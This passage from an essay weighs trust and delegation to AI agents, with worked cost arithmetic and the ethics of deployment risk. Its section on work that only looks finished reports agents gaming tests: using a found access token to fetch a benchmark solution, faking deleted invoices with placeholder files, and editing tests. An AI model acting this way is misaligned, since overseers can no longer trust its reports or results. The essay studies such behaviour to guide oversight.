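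Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply that this conclusion follows only if one assumes from the start that trust is a relation between humans. Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, sides with Hatherley on different grounds, arguing that trust has a function missing from people's dealings with AI.

Durán and Pozzi survey both sides. Some critics think that trusting AI would be harmful even if it were possible. Joanna Bryson, for example, fears that companies would escape responsibility by blaming their software. Defenders of trust in AI take several routes:

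- Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI systems. They compare them to a Berlin key, which its owner can't remove until she has locked the door, and which therefore plays a part in making her lock it.
- Nickel holds that a clinician trusts a system by giving it limited authority to answer certain questions. The obligation to make it work properly falls on its developers.
- Sutrop thinks that talk of trusting AI is really about trusting the people and institutions behind it.

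Durán and Pozzi find difficulties with each. Minimal agency may not be enough to support responsibility, and Nickel's account may really be about trust in developers. Developers can't always foresee what a system will do if it keeps learning. The survey does not settle the dispute.

Nguyen offers a way around it by describing a second form of trust. To trust something in this sense is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. The attitude has two layers, a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will work and a disposition to deflect questions about it. Strong enough evidence can still overcome both. After another driver hit Nguyen's car head-on, Nguyen had the same opinion of the average driver and relied on other drivers as before, but could no longer stop worrying about them.

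Nguyen thinks that this form of trust can even lead to betrayal. People feel betrayed by a failing memory or a shaking hand, though neither has motives, because they had treated it as part of themselves. A collapsing shelf is merely annoying, but people react more sharply when a phone they use all day begins to scroll at random. Nguyen doesn't claim that phones deserve moral criticism, and accepts that trust in people often involves more. Hatherley and Nguyen can therefore both be right, since a patient may be able to trust a program as he trusts the ground but not as he trusts his doctor.

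On this account, the team doesn't trust its agent as long as team members ask after each run whether the code is correct. But they could know that the agent often fails and still trust it. Nguyen imagines a researcher, Esi, who studies how unreliable human memory is but never questions her own memory of what she had for breakfast, so she still trusts it. Likewise, an engineer might tell everyone that AI agents usually get things wrong and still use this one's output without looking at it. He would trust the agent in Nguyen's sense, and his doubts wouldn't protect him from its errors.

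### Trust as a measure of efficiency

Ferrario treats trust as a quantity that all reliance has to some degree, rather than as reliance plus an extra ingredient. Trust falls as the user devotes more resources to monitoring the system, including time, effort and favours asked of colleagues. It rises with the user's confidence that the system will succeed. Ferrario accepts that, on this view, "whenever there is reliance, there is also trust".

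In Ferrario's main example, a lung specialist called Bob uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob relies on it appropriately, meaning he follows its correct predictions and uses his own judgment when it is wrong. But he also studies its documentation, interrupts other doctors on their rounds to ask for second opinions, and has had a data engineer build him an interface to examine how it works. His colleagues do equally well with far less effort. Their reliance is more efficient than Bob's, which in Ferrario's terms means they trust the system more.

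A team that reads every line its 40% agent writes has little trust in it on both counts, since its confidence is low and its monitoring is heavy. Yet it still trusts the agent slightly. (An earlier version of the account, which Durán and Pozzi describe, was stricter. Trust began only when the user was ready to rely on a system without monitoring it, so the team would have had none.)

Despite this low trust, the team's reliance is as appropriate as anyone's if the engineers catch every mistake, because the team then uses only correct code. The checking just takes a lot of work. The team could raise its trust by cancelling the checks, but then faulty code would get through. Ferrario rules out raising trust this way by requiring reliance to be calibrated, so that high trust comes from an accurate view of what the system can do. Trust should therefore be low for an agent that fails most of the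 time.

Heavy monitoring can also lead to more trust later. What Bob learns from his special interface may justify fewer checks next month, and his confidence may grow even if hospital rules prevent him from checking less. The team's checks might show that the agent almost always succeeds at one kind of task, and the team could then check that kind more lightly. If the checks keep showing a 40% success rate on every kind of task, the team should go on checking.

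Durán and Pozzi object that the earlier version leaves it unclear why giving up monitoring should turn reliance into trust. People rely on many things, such as light switches, without constantly updating their beliefs about them. The newer version also makes trust rise with the expected gain, which creates another problem. The dying patient can't monitor her drug and could gain years of life from it, so her trust in it might count as fairly high, even though she expects it to fail and has made a will. Ferrario's measure seems more useful for describing how burdensome someone's reliance is than for explaining what people ordinarily mean by trust.

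### People who use systems they distrust

There is some evidence that people rely on AI systems they doubt. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of short explanations of electrical engineering topics, one from a human source and one from an AI system. Some of the explanations were deliberately wrong. The first round had no source labels. In the next two rounds, the labels were correct in one and swapped in the other.

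The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, but often avoided asking them for fear of seeming incompetent. They readily used AI tools they thought were bad at maths and prone to making things up. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another liked being able to check the AI's answers in private, and admitted to using it "way more than I probably should".

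Eight volunteers from one field can show that this pattern exists, but not how common it is. The researchers also relied on the students' own reports of their habits, which can be imprecise. Nor does frequent use show that someone acts on a system's answers without checking them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a study by Greta Warren and colleagues of how evidence and explanations help people check an AI system's verdicts on factual claims.

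Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI advice and concluded that trust scores don't measure whether that reliance is appropriate. Suppose a system gives correct advice in 80 cases out of 100, and two people each follow it 80 times. One follows the 80 correct suggestions, while the other follows 64 correct ones and 16 wrong ones. Both might report equal trust in the system, but the second person's reliance is much less appropriate. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they provide little evidence about professionals such as the team's engineers.

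None of this research shows whether the people in it were rational. Appropriate reliance depends on whether the advice was correct, but rationality depends on what a person knew at the time and what she stood to gain or lose. Jane made no mistake if she carried her umbrella and it didn't rain. It can be sensible for a student to try a suggestion that turns out to be wrong, if trying it takes a minute. Handing in an unchecked answer can be foolish even if the answer is right. To judge the students, one would need to know how often the AI was right, what they did with its answers, and whether the question could have waited until morning.

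The break-even formula suggests that a gap between trust and reliance need not be an error, since low confidence can justify heavy use when mistakes do little harm. Pal and colleagues note that researchers usually treat such a gap as an error to correct. Avoiding embarrassment is a real benefit that a student may count among the gains from asking an AI system, although it doesn't make the answer more likely to be correct.

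### One reason among others

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers what people should believe when an AI system has proved more reliable than they are. Preemptionism is the view that a user should replace her own reasons with the system's verdict. The main argument for this is the system's record. If a program is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%, a doctor who overrules it whenever they disagree will be right only 80% of the time.

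Lange replies that even a very good system can miss something the user knows, and that its success may lead her to assume that it has already taken her reasons into account. If it gives only a verdict, she also has to abandon her own reasons without getting any in return. Lange therefore treats the system's output as one reason among others. In practice, the user should defer by default but hold back in four situations:

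- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The doctor can make better decisions by keeping her own opinion in the calculation. Suppose there are two equally likely diagnoses, and that she and the program make their mistakes independently. If they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), or about 97%. If they disagree, the chance that the program is right is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%, so she should still favour its diagnosis, but with much less confidence. If the treatment is worth giving only when the diagnosis is more than 85% likely to be right, she should treat the patient when they agree and order another test when they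 don't. A doctor who had discarded her own opinion would be 90% confident in both cases and would treat both patients.

This takes attention, which coping trust was meant to save. It also takes skill, and Lange warns that experts who always defer may lose the ability to notice when they shouldn't. A doctor could reasonably save effort by accepting the program's routine outputs and checking more carefully when one of the four situations arises, but she has to stay alert enough to recognise those situations.

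Lange's default of deferring applies only to systems with a proven advantage, and in 2025 Lange thought few systems had one. The same arithmetic applies to systems that nobody should defer to. If the program were right only 60% of the time, its agreement would raise the doctor's confidence in her own diagnosis from 80% to about 86%, and its disagreement would lower it to about 73%. If her threshold for treating the patient were 85%, a program she rightly doubts could still determine whether she does so.

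## Delegating a task whose result can be checked

The doctor has to treat her patient before she knows which diagnosis was right, but the software team can test its agent's code before using it. If the code is wrong, an engineer writes it by hand, and the team has lost only some time.

### Trying the agent first

An engineer needs 4 hours to write the code herself. Instructing the agent takes her a quarter of an hour, and checking the result takes half an hour. (She can do other work while the agent runs.) She spends this 0.75 hours on every task, and another 4 hours on the 60% of tasks that the agent gets wrong, so her average is

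0.75 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.15 hours.

Trying the agent first saves her 51 minutes per task on average, even though the task takes longer six times in ten. In those cases she spends 4.75 hours instead of 4, and in the rest she spends 0.75 hours.

If *c* is the time for instructing and checking, *H* the time to do the task by hand and *p* the chance of success, delegation saves time when *c* + (1 − *p*)*H* < *H*, which simplifies to

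*p* > *c* / *H*.

For the team, the required success rate is 0.75/4, or about 19%. The earlier break-even formula gives the same answer, with a loss of 0.75 hours and a gain of 3.25. An agent that failed four times in five would still save a little time on average. But if checking took 2 hours instead of half an hour, the agent would have to succeed 56% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the check is perfect, the engineer never makes mistakes, and a failed attempt is worthless but does no damage. Failed attempts are often worth something. If the engineer could repair half of them in an hour each, her average would fall to 2.25 hours.

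### Measured times

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made the same calculation for office work in 44 occupations. On 220 tasks, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review an AI model's attempt. Review alone took 27% as long as the work, compared with an eighth for the team's code, so a model had to succeed more often to be worth trying.

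An attempt counted as a success if expert graders preferred it to a professional's version. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, and trying it first would have slowed people to 0.87 times their normal speed. o4-mini succeeded 29.1% of the time and would have left their speed roughly unchanged. GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time, almost as often as the team's agent, and would have made people 1.12 times as fast, saving about 44 minutes per task.

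Those models are now old, but the break-even point depends mostly on how quickly people can review work, which a better model doesn't necessarily change. Success rates on harder work are still low enough for the break-even point to matter. The best agents now produce passable work on freelance projects about a fifth of the time, up from 2.5% a year earlier, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. An agent with that success rate would barely be worth trying given the team's checking times, and wouldn't be worth trying given the review times in GDPval.

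The time saved by delegating also depends on what counts as failure. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 attempts that had lost to a professional's, they rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. Their most common rating was acceptable but weaker. Someone who needed only usable work, and so redid only the bad and catastrophic attempts, would have redone at most 18% of the tasks and spent about three hours per task instead of nearly seven.

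### Failures that the check misses

Patwardhan and colleagues did not count the cost of mistakes that reviewers miss. Reviewers do miss some, and even the experts in their study agreed only 71% of the time on which of two pieces of work was better.

Suppose the engineer's check misses 10% of the agent's failures, and each missed failure costs the team 40 hours, because someone has to trace the fault weeks later and repair whatever was built on it. Her average becomes

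0.75 + 0.6 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40) = 5.31 hours.

Writing the code by hand takes 4 hours, so delegating no longer saves time. Only 6% of tasks end in a missed failure, but these failures add 2.4 hours to the average. Delegating would still save time if each missed failure added less than about 18 hours.

With the cost fixed at 40 hours, the result depends heavily on how much the check misses:

| Failures missed | Average time per task | Chance that code which passes is correct |
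|---|---|---|
| None | 3.15 hours | 100% |
| 2% | 3.58 hours | 97% |
| 4% | 4.01 hours | 94% |
| 10% | 5.31 hours | 87% |
| 20% | 7.47 hours | 77% |

The team can therefore tolerate a check that misses just under 4% of failures. A slower check may help, but not always enough. If the engineer spent an hour checking instead of half an hour and missed 5% of failures instead of 10%, her average would fall to 4.73 hours, which is still more than if she wrote the code herself.

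Rejecting good code is a much less serious mistake than accepting bad code. If an otherwise perfect check wrongly rejected 10% of the agent's correct results, it would add only about ten minutes per task.

Engineers write faulty code too, so a fair comparison has to include their faults. Suppose that 5% of the engineer's own code contains a fault that nobody catches, and that each fault also takes up 40 hours. Including that time, writing the code by hand takes 6 hours on average, and trying the agent first takes 6.39. If her error rate were above about 7%, delegating would again take less time on average, even with a check that misses one failure in ten.

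The average harm from a missed failure is hard to estimate because most do little harm and a few do a lot. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and an AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor, 17.1% costly to recover from and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are probably more likely to post about dramatic incidents. Still, an average loss of 40 hours of work per missed failure could easily come from 96 failures that waste no time and four that waste 1,000 hours each. A team that had seen only a dozen failures, all harmless, might badly underestimate the average.

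### Work that only looks finished

Automatic tests might realistically miss 10% of failures. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, includes an audit of one model's 712 attempts at 89 command-line tasks. The tests passed 500 attempts. A second AI model read the full record of each passing attempt and judged that 24 had passed by cheating. Counting those as failures, 236 attempts failed and the tests missed 24 of them, or about 10%. The second model may have missed some cheating or mistaken legitimate passes for cheating.

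In one of the 24, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, found an access token on the machine and used it to download the benchmark's solution. The team's agent couldn't download a solution, since nobody has published one for its task, but it could edit the team's tests or write code that returns the values the tests check for.

Cheating can also fool a person who checks the result. *Tmax* (2026) describes an agent that deleted the invoices it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and filled in the results by hand. The automatic tests caught this, but someone glancing at the folder would have seen nothing missing. IT Brew mentions another agent that might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering.

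Cheating rates differ widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, reports agents' average cheating rates across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, it was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate.

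Small differences between these rates could decide whether the team should delegate. Suppose the check catches every honest failure but no cheating, and cheated work is always worthless. Delegating would then save no time if the agent cheated in more than about 2.4% of runs. The average would be 3.44 hours at a cheating rate of 0.8%, but 4.63 hours at 4.1%. For some models, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the rate is above or below 2.4%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an interval from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

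The team shouldn't put a published rate directly into its own calculation, because the test scenarios offer agents an opportunity to cheat, which an ordinary task may not. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, warns that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities the benchmark's designers had planted. IT Brew reports that Opus 5.5 cheats 11% of the time on that benchmark, nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's tests.

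Gray Swan also counts some runs in which the agent does what the user asked. In an example from Faisal, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. This did free the space, so someone who checked only the result would find nothing wrong. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Gray Swan's evaluation of another model. In 6 of 44 runs, the agent adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests.

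Even with a cheating rate of zero, the team's check could pass bad work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) gives examples of agents that got credit for work that didn't meet the requirements. In these cases, the records showed a weak test but no clear attempt to exploit it.

An agent that succeeds on 40% of tasks may cheat more than its published cheating rate suggests, because it often faces tasks it can't do. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with tempting shortcuts. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

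The same work suggests two easy precautions. The team could keep its tests where the agent can't edit them, since simple changes to the test environment reduced cheating by 88% without lowering the success rate. The engineer could also spend part of her half hour reading the record of what the agent did, not just its code, because in 72% of the cases of cheating the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for it.

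### Reviewers with too much to review

The half hour for checking is also the easiest time to cut. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer had told them to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each engineer got approved and merged. The company reached its target after ten months.

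By then the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer approved twice as many pull requests without comment.

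It isn't clear how much this harmed the code. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, so this measure misses unnoticed failures, which matter most in the team's calculation. Approval without comment doesn't prove that a review was careless, since a reviewer may read the code closely and have nothing to add.

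Better agents make this problem worse. With the 40% agent, the engineer spends about a sixth of her time on checking, and most of her checks find something wrong. With a 95% agent and a perfect check, she would spend more than half of her time on checking and find a failure in only one task in twenty, so she might well start to skim. But if a missed failure wastes 40 hours, even a half-hour check that misses one failure in ten saves time on average, as long as the agent succeeds less than about 98.5% of the time.

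The company in the study filled the gap with AI reviewers, which tend to notice the same things as each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers. AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. Such overlap makes a second check less useful. Two checks that each miss 10% of failures would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, but 10% if they missed the same failures. The AI reviewers also found valid problems that the humans had missed, so the team has a better case for adding an AI reviewer to a human one than for adding a second AI reviewer to the first.

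### Trying again

When the agent fails, the engineer can run it again instead of writing the code herself. If the attempts are independent, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78%. If she spends 0.75 hours on each attempt, stops at the first success and writes the code by hand after three failures, her average falls to 2.33 hours.

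An agent's attempts at the same task are rarely independent, because they can fail for the same reason. The instructions may be ambiguous, a file may be missing, or the task may be too hard for the agent. In the extreme case, the agent always succeeds on 40% of tasks and never on the rest. Two more attempts then don't raise the chance of success, and the engineer's average time rises to 4.05 hours, slightly longer than without the agent.

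A more likely case lies in between. Suppose the agent has a 70% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, and the engineer can't tell which kind she has. Its overall success rate is still 40%, but the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 62% instead of 78%. Each failure is also evidence that the task is a hard one:

| Attempt | Chance of success, if all earlier attempts failed |
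|---|---|
| First | 40% |
| Second | 25% |
| Third | 16% |

Each attempt takes 0.75 hours and saves 4 if it succeeds, so it is worth making only if its chance of success is above 19%. The engineer should therefore try twice and then write the code herself.

There is some evidence that real failures cluster like this. The 24 cases of cheating in *K2-Horizon* fell on 10 of the 89 tasks, whereas they would have fallen on about 21 if scattered at random. Attempts can also influence one another if agents share information. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied how cheating spreads among agents in 17 experiments, using programming problems where one of the tests was wrong, so honest code couldn't pass every test.

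Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the effect of repeated attempts, assuming that a model's chance of success stays the same each time. GPT-5 would then make people 1.39 times as fast, compared with 1.12 times for a single attempt. GPT-4o would slow them to 0.46 times their normal speed, since they would review eight attempts on average before finding a good one. Patwardhan and colleagues think their assumption underestimates the models, because a person can improve the instructions after seeing what went wrong. This is a good reason to retry with better instructions, but running the same ones again may only repeat the mistake.

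Retrying also raises the chance that the engineer accepts bad code. If the check misses 10% of failures, three independent attempts raise that chance from 6% to 11%. If each missed failure takes 40 hours, retrying increases her average time from 5.31 hours to 6.40, even though it makes success more likely.

### What the team has to believe

The team can delegate the code while thinking that the agent will probably fail, but it can't doubt the check as much. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time and the team loses 40 hours to each missed failure, the check needs to catch more than 96% of failures. The team needs more confidence in the check when it has less confidence in the agent. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would be worth using even if the check missed three failures out of four, but with one that succeeds 20% of the time, the check could miss no more than about one in 600.

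The team can test this by mixing code with known faults into the agent's normal output, without telling the engineer which is which. If she catches 74 faults in a row, the team can be reasonably confident that she misses fewer than 4%. The faults should resemble the agent's own, because mistakes that a colleague invents may be easier to spot than mistakes in code written to satisfy a particular test. Past failures that were discovered only later would be the best material. The team should repeat the test when her workload grows, since an engineer who catches every fault at five reviews a day may miss some at fifteen.

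Accepting that the check works, without believing it, would be much riskier than accepting that the agent will succeed. If the code isn't ready, the manager finds out at two o'clock. But if she plans on the check catching faults and it doesn't, faulty code passes and all seems well. She may not find out for weeks, and by then the team could have relied on the same check for dozens of other tasks.

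## Deploying a system when others bear the risk

If the engineer's check misses a fault in a tool that only the team uses, the team loses time, but if it misses one in the code for the hospital's infusion pumps, patients get the wrong dose. Suppose the team gains £100,000 if the pump code works and loses £50,000 in refunds if it doesn't. By the break-even formula, the team needs only a one-in-three chance of success, so it would ship code with a 40% chance of working. But if a failure would also do £1.85 million worth of harm to patients, the total loss is £1.9 million and the code needs a 95% chance of working.

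An operator deciding whether to deploy a system can count only its own losses or the losses of everyone affected, and the code and the evidence for it are the same in both calculations. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, warns against counting only the operator's losses. If an operator records only its refunds, fines and legal exposure, a deployment can look efficient because the people it harms are "cheap to compensate" or have no legal claim. The framework therefore counts the damage to everyone a failure affects.

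People may take risks with their own money or health that they may not take with other people's. *Risk Ethics* points out that an expected value calculation makes no moral distinction between the two, so counting everyone's losses misses this difference. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, instead starts by asking who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who decides. One person can have all three roles, as the climber with the old rope does. A pump patient is exposed and may benefit, but doesn't decide.

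Hospitals face the same problem when they use AI systems themselves. Suppose nurses in an emergency department decide which patients need a doctor first, a job known as triage. Giving this job to an AI system would free the nurses for other work, but a patient whom the system wrongly ranked as a minor case might die in the waiting room. The hospital thinks there is a 40% chance that the system would do the job well.

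### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that nobody can decide whether evidence is sufficient without judging how bad a mistake would be. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, or the probability high enough.
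4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Therefore scientists, in their work as scientists, make value judgments.

Rudner supports the fourth premise with two cases from quality control. People should demand a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much weaker evidence is enough to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

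Statisticians make a similar choice whenever they set a significance level, because the mathematics doesn't determine whether to use 5% or 1%. A researcher who tests at the 5% level will report an effect in about one in twenty cases where there is none.

Richard Jeffrey (1956) rejected the first premise, arguing in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave others to act on them. Take the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children needs to be surer of this than a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will let down at least one of them. Even the strictest standard would deprive the vet of a vaccine that is good enough for monkeys. If the scientist reports a probability of, say,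 98%, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether that is high enough.

Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. To report that the probability is 98%, a scientist has to accept that it *is* 98%, which is another hypothesis she could be wrong about. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his own view. He also admitted that his proposal looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability attached.

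A more practical difficulty is that nobody can keep track of so many probabilities. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that people therefore have to treat many uncertain claims as settled, as the manager does when she plans her afternoon, and return to doubt when the stakes rise. Someone who has carefully checked a revolver may say she knows it is unloaded, and still reasonably refuse if another person points it at her head and asks whether he may pull the trigger.

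The debate went quiet after the 1960s, until Heather Douglas revived it in 2000 with *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Douglas takes the term "inductive risk" from Carl Hempel, who used it for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She makes two arguments against Jeffrey. First, people treat scientists as authorities and act on what they say, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their mistakes. Second, scientists take inductive risks long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, decide what to do with doubtful data and interpret the results. The doctor and the vet never hear about most of these choices, so they can't correct for them.

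One of Douglas's examples is research on whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without any dioxin, so researchers must decide how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals to count as an effect. A stricter standard makes them less likely to blame a harmless dose but more likely to miss a real danger. They can reduce both kinds of error only with a better experiment, such as one with more animals. Otherwise, they need to ask whether missing a danger would be worse than raising a false alarm.

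Douglas agrees with Hempel that values help determine how much evidence a person should require but are not evidence themselves, so they don't entitle researchers to believe what they like. The shopkeeper's wish to reform her employee, for example, was not evidence that he would be honest.

### Calling a system good enough

Rudner's argument applies even more directly to the claim that a system is good enough to deploy, because that claim refers to a particular use and judges which errors people should tolerate. Jeffrey could object that a hypothesis about a vaccine doesn't mention what the vaccine is for, but that objection doesn't apply here. Engineers can report a 90% probability that the system makes a dangerous error in fewer than one case in a thousand, but someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable. Jeffrey would accept this, as long as the decision covered only that use.

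He would probably want the system's developer to report its error rate and the hospital to make the decision. But the developer's figure already depends on choices like those in the dioxin studies. A developer might test the system on the records of 1,000 past patients and find that it ranks 950 correctly and 20 wrongly, while experts disagree about the other 30. The system is right 98% of the time if the developer leaves out the disputed cases, and 95% if it counts them as errors. A hospital that required 97% would use the system in the first case and reject it in the second.

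The developer should report both figures, but it can't do this for every choice. It also has to decide which hospitals' records to use, how long a delay counts as dangerous and whether to include children. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. A person deciding for herself can act on a rough sense of the odds, but an adviser has to put something definite in a report, and the choice of wording affects what happens to other people.

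A deployer could also make these choices after seeing the results. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents, warns that a deployer could pick a definition of loss or a safety margin that favours approval, and recommends declaring the decision rule before reading the results. If the hospital writes down in January that it requires 97% and will count disputed cases as errors, its managers will find it harder to justify accepting 95% when they see the results in June.

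### Standards for imposing risk

Even when people agree on the error rate, they disagree about when a hospital may impose the risk. The simplest standard is to choose the option with the highest total expected benefit. Suppose the triage system would prevent 12 deaths a year among the 18,000 patients who speak the local language well, but cause 4 among the 2,000 who don't, because it misclassifies their symptoms. This standard favors using the system, since eight fewer people would die each year. Those eight people have as much claim to live as anyone, and a hospital that rejected the system would have to explain why it let them die.

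But the 2,000 would each face an extra one-in-500 risk of death so that other people could be safer. If only the total matters, a large enough gain to some people can justify any loss to others. *RADE* notes that averages don't show who bears the risk, and it recommends a fixed limit on severe harms to people who haven't accepted the risk, however large the benefit. In this case, the hospital might do better still by leaving nurses to assess the 2,000, since it would then prevent the 12 deaths without causing the 4.

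A second standard is whether the people at risk consent. It explains well why a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who understands the danger and wants the operation, but not on one who refuses. Applied strictly, though, it would rule out most ordinary activities. A driver puts every pedestrian on her route at slight risk and can't ask them all. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two possible solutions, ignoring risks below some threshold or allowing them and compensating the victims, and finds serious practical problems with both. One problem with a threshold is that small risks add up. Someone who faced 10,000 separate one-in-a-million risks would have about a 1% chance of being harmed.

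*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians can accept traffic on these terms, since most of them also gain from deliveries, buses and ambulances. The 2,000 patients could not accept the triage system on the same terms unless it helped them in some other way. The standard is hard to apply to someone who gains almost nothing from an arrangement that is fair to nearly everyone else, such as a recluse who lives beside a main road and never uses it.

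A third standard is that the system does better than the available alternative. *Limits of trust in medical AI* quotes Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that "the accuracy of a system relative to viable alternatives must be a central concern" for anyone who wants people to trust it. This comparison is useful because no option is perfect. If nurses miss 5% of urgent cases and the system would miss 3%, a hospital that rejects the system because 3% is too many will continue to miss 5%.

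This standard requires a fair comparison, which people often don't have. *Limits of trust in medical AI* cites a 2019 review in which a search for studies comparing AI with clinicians returned 31,587 articles, of which only 14 tested both on the same data. Sometimes there are no correct answers to compare with. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) discusses evaluating bids for government contracts, where nobody can look up which bid was best. It proposes comparing pairs of one person and one AI system with the existing pairs of two people, and checking that any difference stays within an acceptable margin. This can show that the new process is about as good as the old one, but if the human reviewers favour familiar companies, a system that copies their bias will still score well.

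The standard is also only as demanding as the alternative to which the system is compared. If a hospital dismisses half its triage nurses, the rest will miss more urgent cases, and a system that was worse than the old team may be better than the new one. The hospital shouldn't get credit for deploying a system that is better than a team it weakened. It should compare the system with what it could reasonably provide, including more nurses.

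Safety engineers often use a fourth standard, which is to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under this standard, a deployer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For example, a nurse could catch nine in ten of the system's dangerous errors by briefly checking every patient it ranks as minor, at a cost of £30,000 a year. The hospital would have to pay for these checks even if the system already did better than nurses alone. It might not have to spend another £2 million to catch half of the remaining errors.

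Unlike a comparison with the alternative, ALARP requires further reasonable precautions even when a system is already safer than what it would replace. But it doesn't rule out systems that remain very dangerous after every reasonable precaution. Suppose a dosing system still killed one patient in 200 after those precautions, while doctors working without it killed one in 2,000. The system would meet the standard, but nobody should use it. ALARP therefore needs an upper limit on risk as well.

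Comparing the triage system with nurses seems the best place to start, since one or the other will triage the patients. The hospital should make that comparison separately for groups who might fare differently, and take easy precautions whatever the result. It can then use expected benefit to help choose among the remaining options.

### Treating patients without knowing which treatment is better

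Doctors have long had to act without believing that one treatment is better than another. In a randomised trial, chance determines which of two treatments a patient gets. A doctor who knew that one was worse would be wrong to let the patient risk getting it. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed that a trial is ethical when there is *clinical equipoise*, meaning that the expert medical community is divided or uncertain about which treatment is better.

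Freedman's condition applies to the medical community as a whole, so an individual doctor doesn't need to be exactly undecided. She may suspect that the new drug is slightly worse and still offer her patients a place in the trial, because colleagues who know as much as she does suspect the opposite. She has a good reason to give the drug without believing in it, since the trial will show which treatment future patients should get.

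Equipoise justifies a trial, but doctors need more evidence before giving the new drug to everyone. How much more depends partly on what else they can offer. Douglas, in *Values in Science*, says that if a disease is usually fatal and has no treatment, people can reasonably accept a new treatment on weaker evidence than they would require for a mild disease or one that doctors already treat well. By the same reasoning, a remote clinic where nobody does triage at night could adopt the AI system on weaker evidence than a hospital with experienced nurses could.

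### Pilots

A pilot gives a deployer some of what doctors get from a trial. Say that the hospital would gain 10 units of value by deploying a triage system that works and lose 20 by deploying one that doesn't, counting the effects on patients as well as its own. With a 40% chance that the system works, full deployment is worth

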